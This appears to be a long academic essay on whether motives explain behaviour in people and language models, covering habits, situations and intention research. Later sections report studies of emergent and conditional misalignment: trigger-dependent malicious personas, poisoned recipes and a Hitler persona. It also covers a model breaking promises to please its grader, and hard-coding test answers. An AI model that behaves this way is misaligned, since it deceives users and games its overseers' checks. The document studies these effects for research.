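Researchers can separate similar motives statistically by checking whether one motive improves a forecast that already includes the other, or whether the answers to two questionnaires form separate clusters. Murayama and Jach argue that these methods show only that the questionnaires measure something different, not how the motives themselves differ.

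If the questionnaires don't measure a motive, something else must explain why they predict exam results, career choices and well-being. Murayama and Jach suggest that each question reflects part of the underlying processes, such as how good it feels to learn something or how often a person looks things up, and that each of these parts may affect the outcome directly. Similarly, a car's inspection score adds up the state of the brakes, tyres and lights. It may predict accidents well, but there is no "roadworthiness" inside the car that acts on the brakes. Their suggestion would also explain why questionnaires and laboratory tasks meant to measure the same motive often give different results, since they may reflect different parts of the underlying processes.

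### How a system can seem to need competence

To show what they would put in place of the black box, Murayama and Jach use a theory of learning that Murayama published in 2022. It treats information as a reward, and it has five steps:

1. The learner notices a gap in what it knows.
2. It estimates how rewarding the missing information would be.
3. If the estimate is high enough, it looks for the information.
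4. Finding the information is rewarding, so the learner values similar information more highly in future.
5. The new information joins what it already knows and reveals further gaps.

The theory doesn't give a formula for the value of information, but a simple program can illustrate the loop. Suppose the program estimates the value of an answer to a question about birds at 0.5 and the effort of a search at 0.4, so it searches. The answer turns out to be worth 1, and the program moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards that figure, to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. After a second answer worth 1, the estimate is 0.68, and after a third it is about 0.74. If each answer also raises two new questions, the number of open questions grows from one to two, then three, then four. The program then has more searches to run about birds and a higher estimate of what each answer is worth.

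Nothing in this program represents mastery or competence, though someone watching it might say that it needs to master the subject. The theory also separates exploration from lasting interest, which the need for competence lumps together. Exploration comes from the value of information (steps 2 and 3), while lasting interest comes from new knowledge revealing new gaps (step 5). We therefore expect a subject whose answers raise few further questions, such as the capitals of the world, to hold most people's interest for a while but not for years.

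Murayama and Jach give other, similar examples. In a 1959 experiment, people who were paid very little to tell someone that a dull task was fun came to rate it as more enjoyable. Psychologists usually attribute this to a motive to keep beliefs consistent with actions. In 1996, Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper reproduced various findings of this type with a simple neural network that had no such motive built in. For the need to belong, Murayama and Jach offer only a sketch, which they say is not even a hypothesis. A person in a group gets a steady supply of pleasant contact, and this may be enough to keep her there without any general need to belong.

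These models show that a system can behave as if it needed competence or consistency without representing that need. They don't show that people work this way, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They also don't refute the necessity claim, because the program that learns about birds still assigns value to information and acts to get it. It therefore has motivation in the broad sense, even though it has no need for competence.

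### Smaller black boxes

In a commentary, Nathalie André and the psychologist Roy Baumeister object that Murayama and Jach's theory relies on rewards without explaining why anything is rewarding. They argue that a reward is rewarding because someone wants it. The same thing can delight one person and leave another indifferent, so its appeal cannot lie in the thing alone. They also point out that a gap in knowledge is not enough to make people curious. We know that we don't know the phone numbers of strangers in distant cities, but we don't try to find them out. And they doubt that the theory could extend to sex, power or saving money for future needs, since people don't pursue these mainly to fill gaps in their knowledge.

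Murayama and Jach had already conceded part of this in the article, where they admit that their theory assumes something like a motivation to seek rewarding information, and that nobody can remove every such assumption without describing the basic biology. But they think the assumptions become narrower at each step. "She needs to feel competent" becomes "she values information of this kind", which might become "she values information that reduces her uncertainty". At some point few people would still speak of a motive. For example, we could posit a motive to look at moving things to explain why we turn towards movement at the edge of our vision, but it would be of little use.

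This seems to be a good answer to the problem of agents inside agents. Daniel Dennett made a similar point about AI programs in the 1970s. A programmer may divide a clever task among simpler agents, and divide their tasks among simpler ones still, as long as the last agents are simple enough for a machine to replace. The regress is a problem only if each inner agent is as clever as the one it is supposed to explain. However, Murayama and Jach have not yet reached the simplest agents. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a learner notices a gap in its knowledge, or which information it will find rewarding. André and Baumeister are right that this is a large omission, because most of the differences between people's interests would have to come from what the theory leaves out.

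In their response, Murayama and Jach add that evolution may have shaped what we find rewarding without giving us general motives. People might have evolved separate processes that make them enjoy company, notice faces and suffer when others reject them, with no central social motive behind them. Murayama and Jach see no good evidence of a brain signal that makes people social or competent in general. This is a fair challenge to the idea of general motives, but the lack of a single signal doesn't rule out a motive spread over several brain systems.

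Wurm, van der Ham and Schomaker raise a different problem: a program can imitate behaviour without working as the brain does. Many researchers concluded from brain scans that certain regions calculate the value of each option, as the most common reward-learning models do. More recent work suggests that models which adjust the tendency to act, without calculating values, may fit the evidence better. Murayama and Jach agree that evidence from the brain can help decide between models. Until someone tests their theory this way, the loop of curiosity is one possible mechanism among several.

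### Whether psychologists had already opened the box

Several commentators replied that research on motivation has been about mechanisms for decades. Custers, Eitam and Higgins point to incentive theory, which replaced drive theory in the 1970s and 1980s. On this theory, a need changes how attractive the opportunities around a person are, rather than pushing him into action. The smell of bread draws a hungry man into a bakery, but he would walk past if he had just eaten. Research by Custers, Eitam and Higgins themselves suggests that people tend to repeat movements whose effects they predicted correctly, even when nothing else rewards them. This could be part of what psychologists call a need for control. Marco Del Giudice describes a system in which emotions connect broad motives to particular plans. Fear, for instance, gives a general-purpose planner the urgent goal of avoiding danger,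 and the planner works out how.

Murayama and Jach answer with the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the steps it uses to compute it. Suppose we know that a child can multiply 6 by 48. She may add 48 six times, or she may add 6 × 40 and 6 × 8. We can find out which by timing her. If she adds repeatedly, multiplying by 6 should take her about twice as long as multiplying by 3, but if she splits the number up, the times should be more similar. Murayama and Jach think that many theories of motivation stop at the equivalent of "she multiplies". From such a theory we may learn that people work harder for outcomes they value more, but not how they arrive at the value. They ask what information passes from the broad goals to the narrow ones in Del Giudice's system, and how several goals combine to produce one action.

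They accept that this is a matter of degree and that their own theory is also incomplete. That concession weakens their case against the field as a whole. If every theory leaves out some steps, they have shown that the existing ones need more detail, not that the motives in them are mere labels. They do have a practical reason for wanting that detail. A drug can save lives before anyone knows how it works, but knowing makes it easier to design a better one. Similarly, giving pupils choices sometimes improves their well-being, but to make it work more often we would need to know why it works.

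### Whether motives are causes

Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, argues that motives are real causes. On a common view of causation, which he thinks Murayama and Jach share, A causes B if changing A is an effective way to change B. If we make someone thirstier, she drinks more, so thirst causes drinking. If we change someone's need for competence, his exploration changes, so that need is also a cause, even though it works through a process that rewards information.

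He also objects that their reasoning would imply that only the smallest particles cause anything. If a lower-level process takes over the causal role of the motive it explains, then brain cells take over the role of that process, atoms take over the role of the brain cells, and so on.

Murayama and Jach don't respond to the point about particles, which seems to refute any argument that motives can't be causes just because something underlies them. They concentrate on whether anyone has ever changed a high-level motive without changing anything else. Sheldon and Ryan argued in their commentary that experiments show the effects of needs. Suppose researchers train teachers to give pupils more say in their work, and the pupils do better. The training had an effect, but it may also have made the teachers friendlier or their lessons clearer, so we can't be sure that it worked by satisfying a need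 for autonomy. These other explanations are harder to rule out when the need is vague.

Murayama and Jach prefer to think of high-level motives as useful fictions, a view the philosopher Marko Jurjako attributed to them and they accept. His examples include the equator and the average person. We can calculate with the average person and make good forecasts about her, but she doesn't exist and can't do anything. Murayama and Jach distinguish this view from dismissing motives as excuses people make up afterwards, because a fiction can still guide research and practical decisions. They take a similar view of personality traits, which some psychologists treat as summaries of how a person tends to feel and act from moment to moment. "Talkative" may then describe how often someone talks without identifying what makes her talk.

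But not every summary is a fiction in this sense. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules, yet temperature is a real cause. A thermometer gives the same reading at a given temperature whether the gas was heated by a flame or by compression. This isn't true of the average person. We could raise average income by the same amount by giving every household a little or one household a fortune, and the effects on what people buy would be very different.

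Experiments could therefore test whether a motive is more like temperature or the average person. Researchers could try to strengthen people's need for competence by giving them hard puzzles, offering them honest criticism and letting them watch an expert. If all three methods made people explore more, persist longer and ask for more feedback, in much the same proportions, the need would be like temperature. It would be more like an average if each method affected a different part of their behaviour. According to Murayama and Jach, studies of motivation often give different results depending on how researchers measure or change the motive, which counts in favour of the view that motives are like averages.

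Scarantino himself criticises the need for competence for covering too many different things, from a student trying out university courses to a rat exploring a maze. He compares it to air, which is a mixture and supports few useful generalisations in chemistry, whereas water is a single substance and supports many. So the two sides largely agree that the need for competence is a poor cause to cite when explaining behaviour. They disagree about whether narrower motives would have the same fault, and the argument so far gives little reason to think they would.

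### What "this model wants X" adds

The same dispute arises about machines, except that we can know every calculation a machine performs. Dennett described three ways of predicting a system, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can apply the laws of physics to its parts. We can assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating the system as an agent with beliefs and desires and asking what it would be sensible for that agent to do. Someone playing chess against a computer can't follow its circuits, but by assuming that it wants to win, she can expect it to take her queen if she leaves it undefended.

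Dennett thought this was more than a shortcut. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order shares by phone, they could predict each movement of his fingers as he dialled and each vibration of his vocal cords. But unless they also saw him as someone who wanted to buy shares, they would miss that countless other movements and sounds, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts, but the chair falls over if we tilt it until that point is no longer above its legs.

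A complete description of the computations of the language model in the maze would list billions of multiplications and additions. Working through the list is the same as running the model, so it gives us the model's next move but little idea of what it would do in a maze we haven't tried. The description "This model wants keys" is much less exact, but it applies to new mazes. It leads us to expect the model to go out of its way for a key, find another route if a wall blocks the first, and collect both keys if there are two. It could also be true of two models that perform different calculations. MacDermott and colleagues' measure quantifies this kind of gain in prediction.

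Saying that the model wants keys is useful only if it predicts the model's behaviour better than other explanations do. The model may instead want only to reach the goal square, and pick up the key in case it opens something on the way. To test this, we could tell the model that the key opens nothing. If it then leaves the key alone, it was probably treating the key as a means of reaching the goal, and a sentence in the prompt is enough to stop the detours. If it still goes to the key, it may want keys or have something more like a habit. We could start to distinguish these by blocking its usual route, since a model that wants keys should look for another way round.

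All of this concerns prediction. If we also mean that a state inside the model makes it collect keys, we are making a causal claim, and Murayama and Jach would ask what that state is. Researchers can answer this more easily for a language model than for a person, because they can record and change its activations. But a problem like the one with self-esteem and maths results can still arise. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears whenever the model heads for a key, and the model picks up more keys when they strengthen it. The pattern might represent wanting a key, or it might only represent that a key is nearby. In the second case, strengthening the pattern would make the model respond to keys that aren't there, so the researchers should also ask the model where the keys are and check whether strengthening the pattern changes its answers.

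## The case that habits, situations and roles do more than goals

Even if motives cause behaviour, other causes may account for more of it. A man who drives to his old office on the first morning of a new job doesn't want to go there, but he has driven that route for six years. Some psychologists think that much of what people do is habit of this kind, while others think that it depends mainly on the situation. Some AI researchers explain what a language model does by the role it is playing. They can all accept that people have goals, but not that goals are the main organising principle of behaviour.

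### Habits that need no value

Researchers often model a habit as a stored value. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes this account, in which people learn from rewards and punishments how valuable an action is in a certain setting, then choose the action with the highest expected value without considering what they need now. Such a habit doesn't depend on current goals, but it still depends on how good the action's past results were.

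Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that habits need no such record. In their model, a person strengthens a response to a situation simply by making it. Each available response has a strength H, which changes after every choice:

new H = old H + α × (c − old H)

Here c is 1 for the response the person made and 0 for all others, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast habits form. Reward doesn't appear in the rule.

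Suppose a woman's office has two coffee machines and the one on the right is broken, so she uses the one on the left all week. On Thursday the office switches that machine to cheaper beans, and the coffee becomes undrinkable. The table shows the strength of her habit, with α = 0.2, and a stored value for comparison. The stored value follows the same rule, except that c is 1 for good coffee and 0 for bad.

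| Morning | Coffee | Habit strength | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Good | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tuesday | Good | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wednesday | Good | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Thursday | Bad | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Friday | Bad | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The two accounts agree until Wednesday. After that, the stored value gives her less and less reason to use the machine, while her habit of using it keeps growing. If someone repairs the other machine over the weekend and she uses it on Monday, her old habit falls to 0.54 and a new one starts at 0.20. The old habit weakens only when she does something else, however bad the coffee is.

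The full model also includes a goal-directed process that considers outcomes. It competes with habit for control, and habit gets more weight when it is strong and when the person's actions make little difference to outcomes. The model reproduces the finding that a rat with enough practice will keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. It also explains why people who choose repeatedly between the same options tend to repeat their last choice, even when the rewards give them no reason to.

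Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, removed stored values in another way. In the models they describe, an action that earns a reward becomes more likely in that situation, but the learner directly adjusts its tendency to act, without using an estimate of what the action is worth. Computer scientists call these policy-gradient methods. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) objects that such a learner can act without values but still needs them to learn. For example, a learner that has just earned five points will usually learn faster if it can compare them with what it normally earns. The objection doesn't apply to Miller and colleagues' rule for habits, which doesn't use reward.

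Experiments on people partly support the rule. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned them. Responses made more often became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures. But in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, extra practice did not make people more likely to keep responding for an outcome that had lost its value, although they said the responses felt more automatic. One possible reason is that strong habits take weeks or months to form, much longer than most experiments last. Repetition alone can apparently bias a choice, but it is less clear that it can produce a habit as strong as the driver's.

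Someone who puts motives first can reply that people usually have a reason to repeat an action. The woman went to the coffee machine because she wanted coffee. Miller and colleagues' rule explains how her habit grew but not why she made the first trip, which their model attributes to the goal-directed process. Habits can also serve goals. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found that a practised sequence of actions helped people when it matched what they were trying to do.

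This is a good explanation of where habits come from, but a weaker reply to the predictive claim. If a goal set up a habit years ago and the habit now runs without it, we can predict what the woman will do next month better from what she did last month than from what she currently wants. Some habits also never had much of a goal behind them. A student may sit in the same seat all term because it was the only free one on the first day.

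### The power of the situation

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict behaviour from personality traits. He found that measures of a trait rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between people. A child who cheats in a spelling test, for example, may be honest about money. Mischel's main target was traits, but the same difficulty applies to motives, since a lasting need for achievement should affect behaviour in more than one setting.

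Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett argued in *The Person and the Situation* (1991) that small details of a situation often matter more than anything we know about the person. One of their examples is an experiment that John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. Seminary students on their way to give a short talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among those who thought they had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The students' answers to questions about why they were religious did not predict who would stop.

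Another of their examples comes from Yale, where Howard Leventhal and colleagues tried in 1965 to persuade students to have a tetanus injection. A frightening leaflet gave students a more favourable view of the injection than a milder one did, but hardly any more of them had it, and only about 3% of all those who read a leaflet went to the clinic. When the researchers added a campus map and asked students to work out when they could go, 28% went. The students already had a motive, and the map and a few minutes' planning made many more of them act on it. Ross and Nisbett thought that we overlook such details because we habitually explain people's behaviour by their character.

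Critics replied that situations look less powerful when we measure their effects in the same way as those of traits. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments, including the one at the seminary, into correlations. The correlations were around 0.4, not much higher than Mischel's figure.

Single actions are also hard to predict from anything. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of r, then the average over k situations and the average over another k have a correlation of:

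k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 10, this is 3 ÷ 3.7 = 0.81. So a person's record over ten situations can be a good guide to his overall behaviour in the next ten, even if it is a poor guide to what he will do in any one of them. This supports the idea that people are consistent, but it doesn't necessarily show that their motives make them so, because habits would give the same result.

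A better reply for the motivation-first side is that people choose many of their situations. Suppose a man drinks in pubs but never at home, so pubs seem to make him drink. If he decides to stop drinking and spends his evenings at the gym instead, his goal has changed his situation, which has changed his behaviour. In 2016 Angela Duckworth and colleagues asked some students to remove temptations, for instance by putting their phones out of sight, and asked others to rely on willpower. Over the following week, those who had changed their surroundings did better at meeting their study goals. The new surroundings helped them, but only because they had arranged those surroundings to serve a goal.

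But people can't choose situations they don't foresee, and no student at the seminary had chosen to be late. Mischel later took a middle position. He and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable patterns of the form "if this happens, he does that". One boy may hit other children when they tease him but take criticism calmly from adults, while another does the reverse. Mischel and Shoda explained such patterns by what the boy wants and how he interprets what is happening. On this view, a goal can affect behaviour in nearly every situation and still seem to have little effect in any study that ignores the situation.

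### How a language model gets a role

A language model can't choose its situation in this way, at least in an ordinary conversation. Its situation is whatever is in the prompt, and changing the prompt can change its behaviour completely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and say the idea is older than their paper.

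Their account starts with a model that has only learned to predict text. They gave one such model the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model had David give her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. A model that has learned from enough stories, speeches and arguments can produce a huge range of characters in this way, including fictional robots.

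An AI assistant is another character that a language model can simulate. Researchers made early assistants without post-training by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most probable continuation was another helpful answer. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant, and they argue that post-training makes it more definite and reliable but doesn't replace it with something of a different kind. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the answer in it, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

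The idea that models learn roles explains a result that surprised many researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to give users computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want. Someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, so a model that learned this role would probably show malice elsewhere. If training only strengthened particular responses, it should have produced more bad code and little else. The effect mostly disappears when the users in the training examples ask for flawed code, because a helpful assistant might well write the same code on request.

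Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded a desire for paperclips, but an AI that wants to make them is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. So the model seems to have taken the goal from the kind of character the prompt suggested.

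### Bad behaviour that needs a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that when training changes a model's role, it often doesn't change it everywhere. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it general questions, with and without a mention of the sea. None of its answers was misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were when they asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The figure was zero for a user bored on a road trip and 8.7% for one bored on a fishing trip.

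In another experiment, they mixed Betley's flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the resulting models on general questions, first with no special instructions and then with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Flawed code in training | No instructions | Answer inside Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
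| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, the format of the answer mattered far more than the amount of flawed code. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, misaligned answers fell sharply, to 0.41% with the coding instruction, but this was still about ten times the rate without that instruction.

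They also trained GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When they trained it without any special instruction, it said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked questions in the same format. They then trained new copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies nearly always called themselves Hitler when given the instruction and almost never did without it. Some also called themselves Hitler when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although results varied greatly between copies.

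This resembles habit in that a familiar cue brings out a response, but the models were not repeating what they had practised, since none of the recipes was about making money. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models had learned "conditional personas", roles that appear only in certain contexts. This fits Marks and colleagues' account, but adds that one model can have several versions of the Assistant and that trivial features of a prompt can determine which one appears. Dubiński's team produced these roles deliberately and on a small scale, and most answers were harmless even with the Python instruction, so we shouldn't assume that the models people use every day are this easy to trigger.

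### Goals inside a role

People who put motivation first can reply that a role includes goals. A villain has to want something, and a wish to do harm is the simplest link between poisoned fish and crooked business advice. Marks and colleagues would agree with much of this. They list goals and preferences among the Assistant's traits and use them to make predictions. For instance, if the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, they expect it to prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

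One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect even text it isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which task to give it, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They found the same tendency across 50 versions with different tasks, some with heads and tails swapped. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

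But a person or model playing a role can sound as if they have a goal without pursuing it. An actor can speak like a villain all evening and harm nobody. Dubiński and colleagues counted misaligned answers, which doesn't show whether their models would work around an obstacle to do harm. Some evidence also suggests that the reasons written into a role matter less than we might expect. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models on the same rules with different reasons for following them and found that the reasons made little difference to the models' behaviour.

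Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could serve a goal that none of its roles has. Imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so neither character deceives anyone, but the user still doesn't get the answer. In the second case, we would predict the model's behaviour better from what its developers rewarded than from either character's goals.

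The reply is right that goals and roles aren't strictly rivals, but it requires giving up part of the original claim. If an instruction about Python code can bring out a malicious character, something other than a goal has determined which goals the model acts on. A motive that appears and disappears with the format of the answer can still organise one conversation, but it can't explain what the model does across all of them.

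### Whether reward becomes the goal

There might still be a more stable motive underneath the roles, such as wanting reward. Post-training adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, but in 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this doesn't mean the network ends up wanting reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts a piece of rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that have just recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. It doesn't strengthen a plan to get the button pressed, because the network hasn't formed one. The robot may later learn what the button does. But if it has come to want rubbish in bins, it has a reason not to press the button itself, since that would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up. Turner concluded that reward shapes what a network does without automatically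 becoming what it wants. Similarly, evolution favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants, but leaving descendants isn't most people's main aim in life.

Under Turner's strict definition, a system wants reward only if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that passes a programming test by hard-coding the expected answers has cheated, but that doesn't show that it wants reward in this sense.

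In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay was about policy-gradient methods, the same family that Bennett and colleagues use to describe animals. Language models pose a bigger problem for his argument. Turner's robot starts training with no information about reward, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about it. The model may therefore represent what the grader rewards from the start of post-training, and training can then strengthen that representation. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that mainly pursues reward for its own sake.

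Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some copies learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the opposite. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

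The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers changed only how the documents described each side's preferences, which makes this much better evidence than a model's remarks about wanting a high score.

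These results count against the simple view that reward only strengthens responses, because the late version changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. They fit the motivation-first view better, with the grader's approval as the goal. But Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on context, and a model might consider the grader in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, and only the first would contradict Turner.

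## How well motives predict what people do

To test whether motives predict human behaviour, researchers can change what people want and see whether they act differently, or measure how much each person wants something and see whether those who want it most do most to get it. In short experiments, people who stop wanting something usually stop working for it. But differences in motivation between people predict only a small part of the differences in how well they do at work or school.

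### Making an outcome unwanted

Reward devaluation, also called outcome devaluation, tests whether a rat still presses a lever for food it no longer wants. An experimenter can put the rat off the food by making it feel sick after eating it, or by letting it eat its fill before the test. The rat gets no food during the test, because otherwise it could learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without food, it has a reason to press less only if it remembers what the lever produced and no longer wants it.

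*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less for food they no longer wanted, while rats with much more training kept pressing. If the same is true of people, what someone wants predicts her new behaviour well but is a poor guide to anything she has done hundreds of times.

By 2018 only one experiment had found this effect of practice in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat as much as they liked of one. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were full of, but those who had trained for three days tended to keep pressing. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits of this kind in five experiments:

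| Task | People | Less practice | More practice | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins began to cost points |
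| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they had had enough |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they had had enough |

In every experiment, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. After the researchers disconnected one wrist from the shock equipment, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist. In the noise experiment, responses for the ear without an earpiece fell by 79%, while those for the other ear did not fall. More practice did not reliably make people less flexible in any experiment. In the three experiments with coins or snacks, the results were about four times as probable if practice made no difference as if it did. The results for shocks and noises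 did not clearly favour either possibility.

Someone who puts motives first can conclude that what people wanted predicted their behaviour in these tasks far better than how often they had practised, but not that habits are weak in general. People trained for three days at most, whereas a diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues found that a new habit took 66 days to form on average and sometimes as long as 254. In all five experiments, people also made some responses for unwanted outcomes, especially snacks, which could be a sign of habit. Someone may also have a strong habit but suppress it while concentrating on a test, so a person who keeps pressing may have either a strong habit or weak control over her actions.

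Later studies have had more success in producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a mobile game in which people who trained for longer did become less sensitive to devaluation. However, the players who engaged most were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. Repetition alone therefore can't explain who formed a habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that makes people inflexible in about an hour. Its designers had to exclude about half the participants from one experiment and 30% from another, and they have not yet tested whether the task predicts everyday habits.

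Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take a goal-directed action for a habit if the outcome has not lost enough of its value. In the New York experiment, people ate an average of 40 grams of the snack they were supposed to get tired of. Some of them may still have wanted a little more, in which case their few extra presses were goal-directed.

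Everyday habits give stronger evidence that people can act against what they currently want. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. The same habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate in a meeting room. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes a study in which people made plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". The plans disrupted a response they had practised for five days in a laboratory, but did not stop them smoking. Smokers may still want to smoke, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of habit, but it suggests that responses practised for a few days are a poor model of habits built over years.

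### From intentions to actions

Outside the laboratory, researchers often ask people what they intend to do and later check whether they did it. An intention to exercise three times a week is closer to the behaviour than a general need for achievement is, so we would expect it to predict the behaviour better. McDermott (2016) cites a review by Paschal Sheeran that found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour.

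A correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour means that intentions explain 28% of the variance in behaviour (0.53² = 0.28). If we forecast each person's behaviour from their intention, our squared errors will be 28% smaller on average than if we forecast the average behaviour for everyone. This share is about three times the 9% implied by Mischel's ceiling for personality traits, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

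Intentions may also predict who won't act better than who will. Suppose 60 people out of 100 intend to have a health check and 30 of them have one, while only 3 of the other 40 do. The correlation between intention and action is 0.44. If we know only what people intend, we can be fairly sure that those who don't intend to go will stay away, but those who do are equally likely to go or not. Prestwich (2015) describes a 1998 study in which Orbell and Sheeran divided people by intention and action in this way and found that the gap between the two came mainly from people who meant to act and didn't.

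A correlation doesn't show that the intention causes the behaviour, since a regular runner's habit may explain both her intention to run next week and the run itself. Researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving one a treatment that strengthens the intention. Regular runners are equally likely to be in either group, so if the treated group runs more by a margin too large to be chance, the treatment must be responsible.

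Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that tested whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. If the amount people exercise follows a bell curve, a change of 0.36 would move someone from the midpoint to exercising more than about 64% of people.

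This result is close to what the correlational studies would lead us to expect, although Prestwich takes it to mean that intentions control behaviour less than those studies had suggested. If the correlation of 0.53 came entirely from the effect of intentions on behaviour, we would expect strengthening intentions by 0.66 to change behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35. The experiments found 0.36. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* correctly warns that how well something predicts behaviour doesn't tell us how much changing it will change behaviour, but the fall from 0.66 to 0.36 is not in itself evidence that the correlations were misleading.

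This calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of studies. The treatments may also have changed behaviour in ways that didn't involve intentions. A talk about exercise might strengthen people's intentions and also tell them where the nearest gym is, in which case the stronger intentions would explain only part of the change in behaviour. McDermott contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which covered physical activity and found a weaker effect on behaviour.

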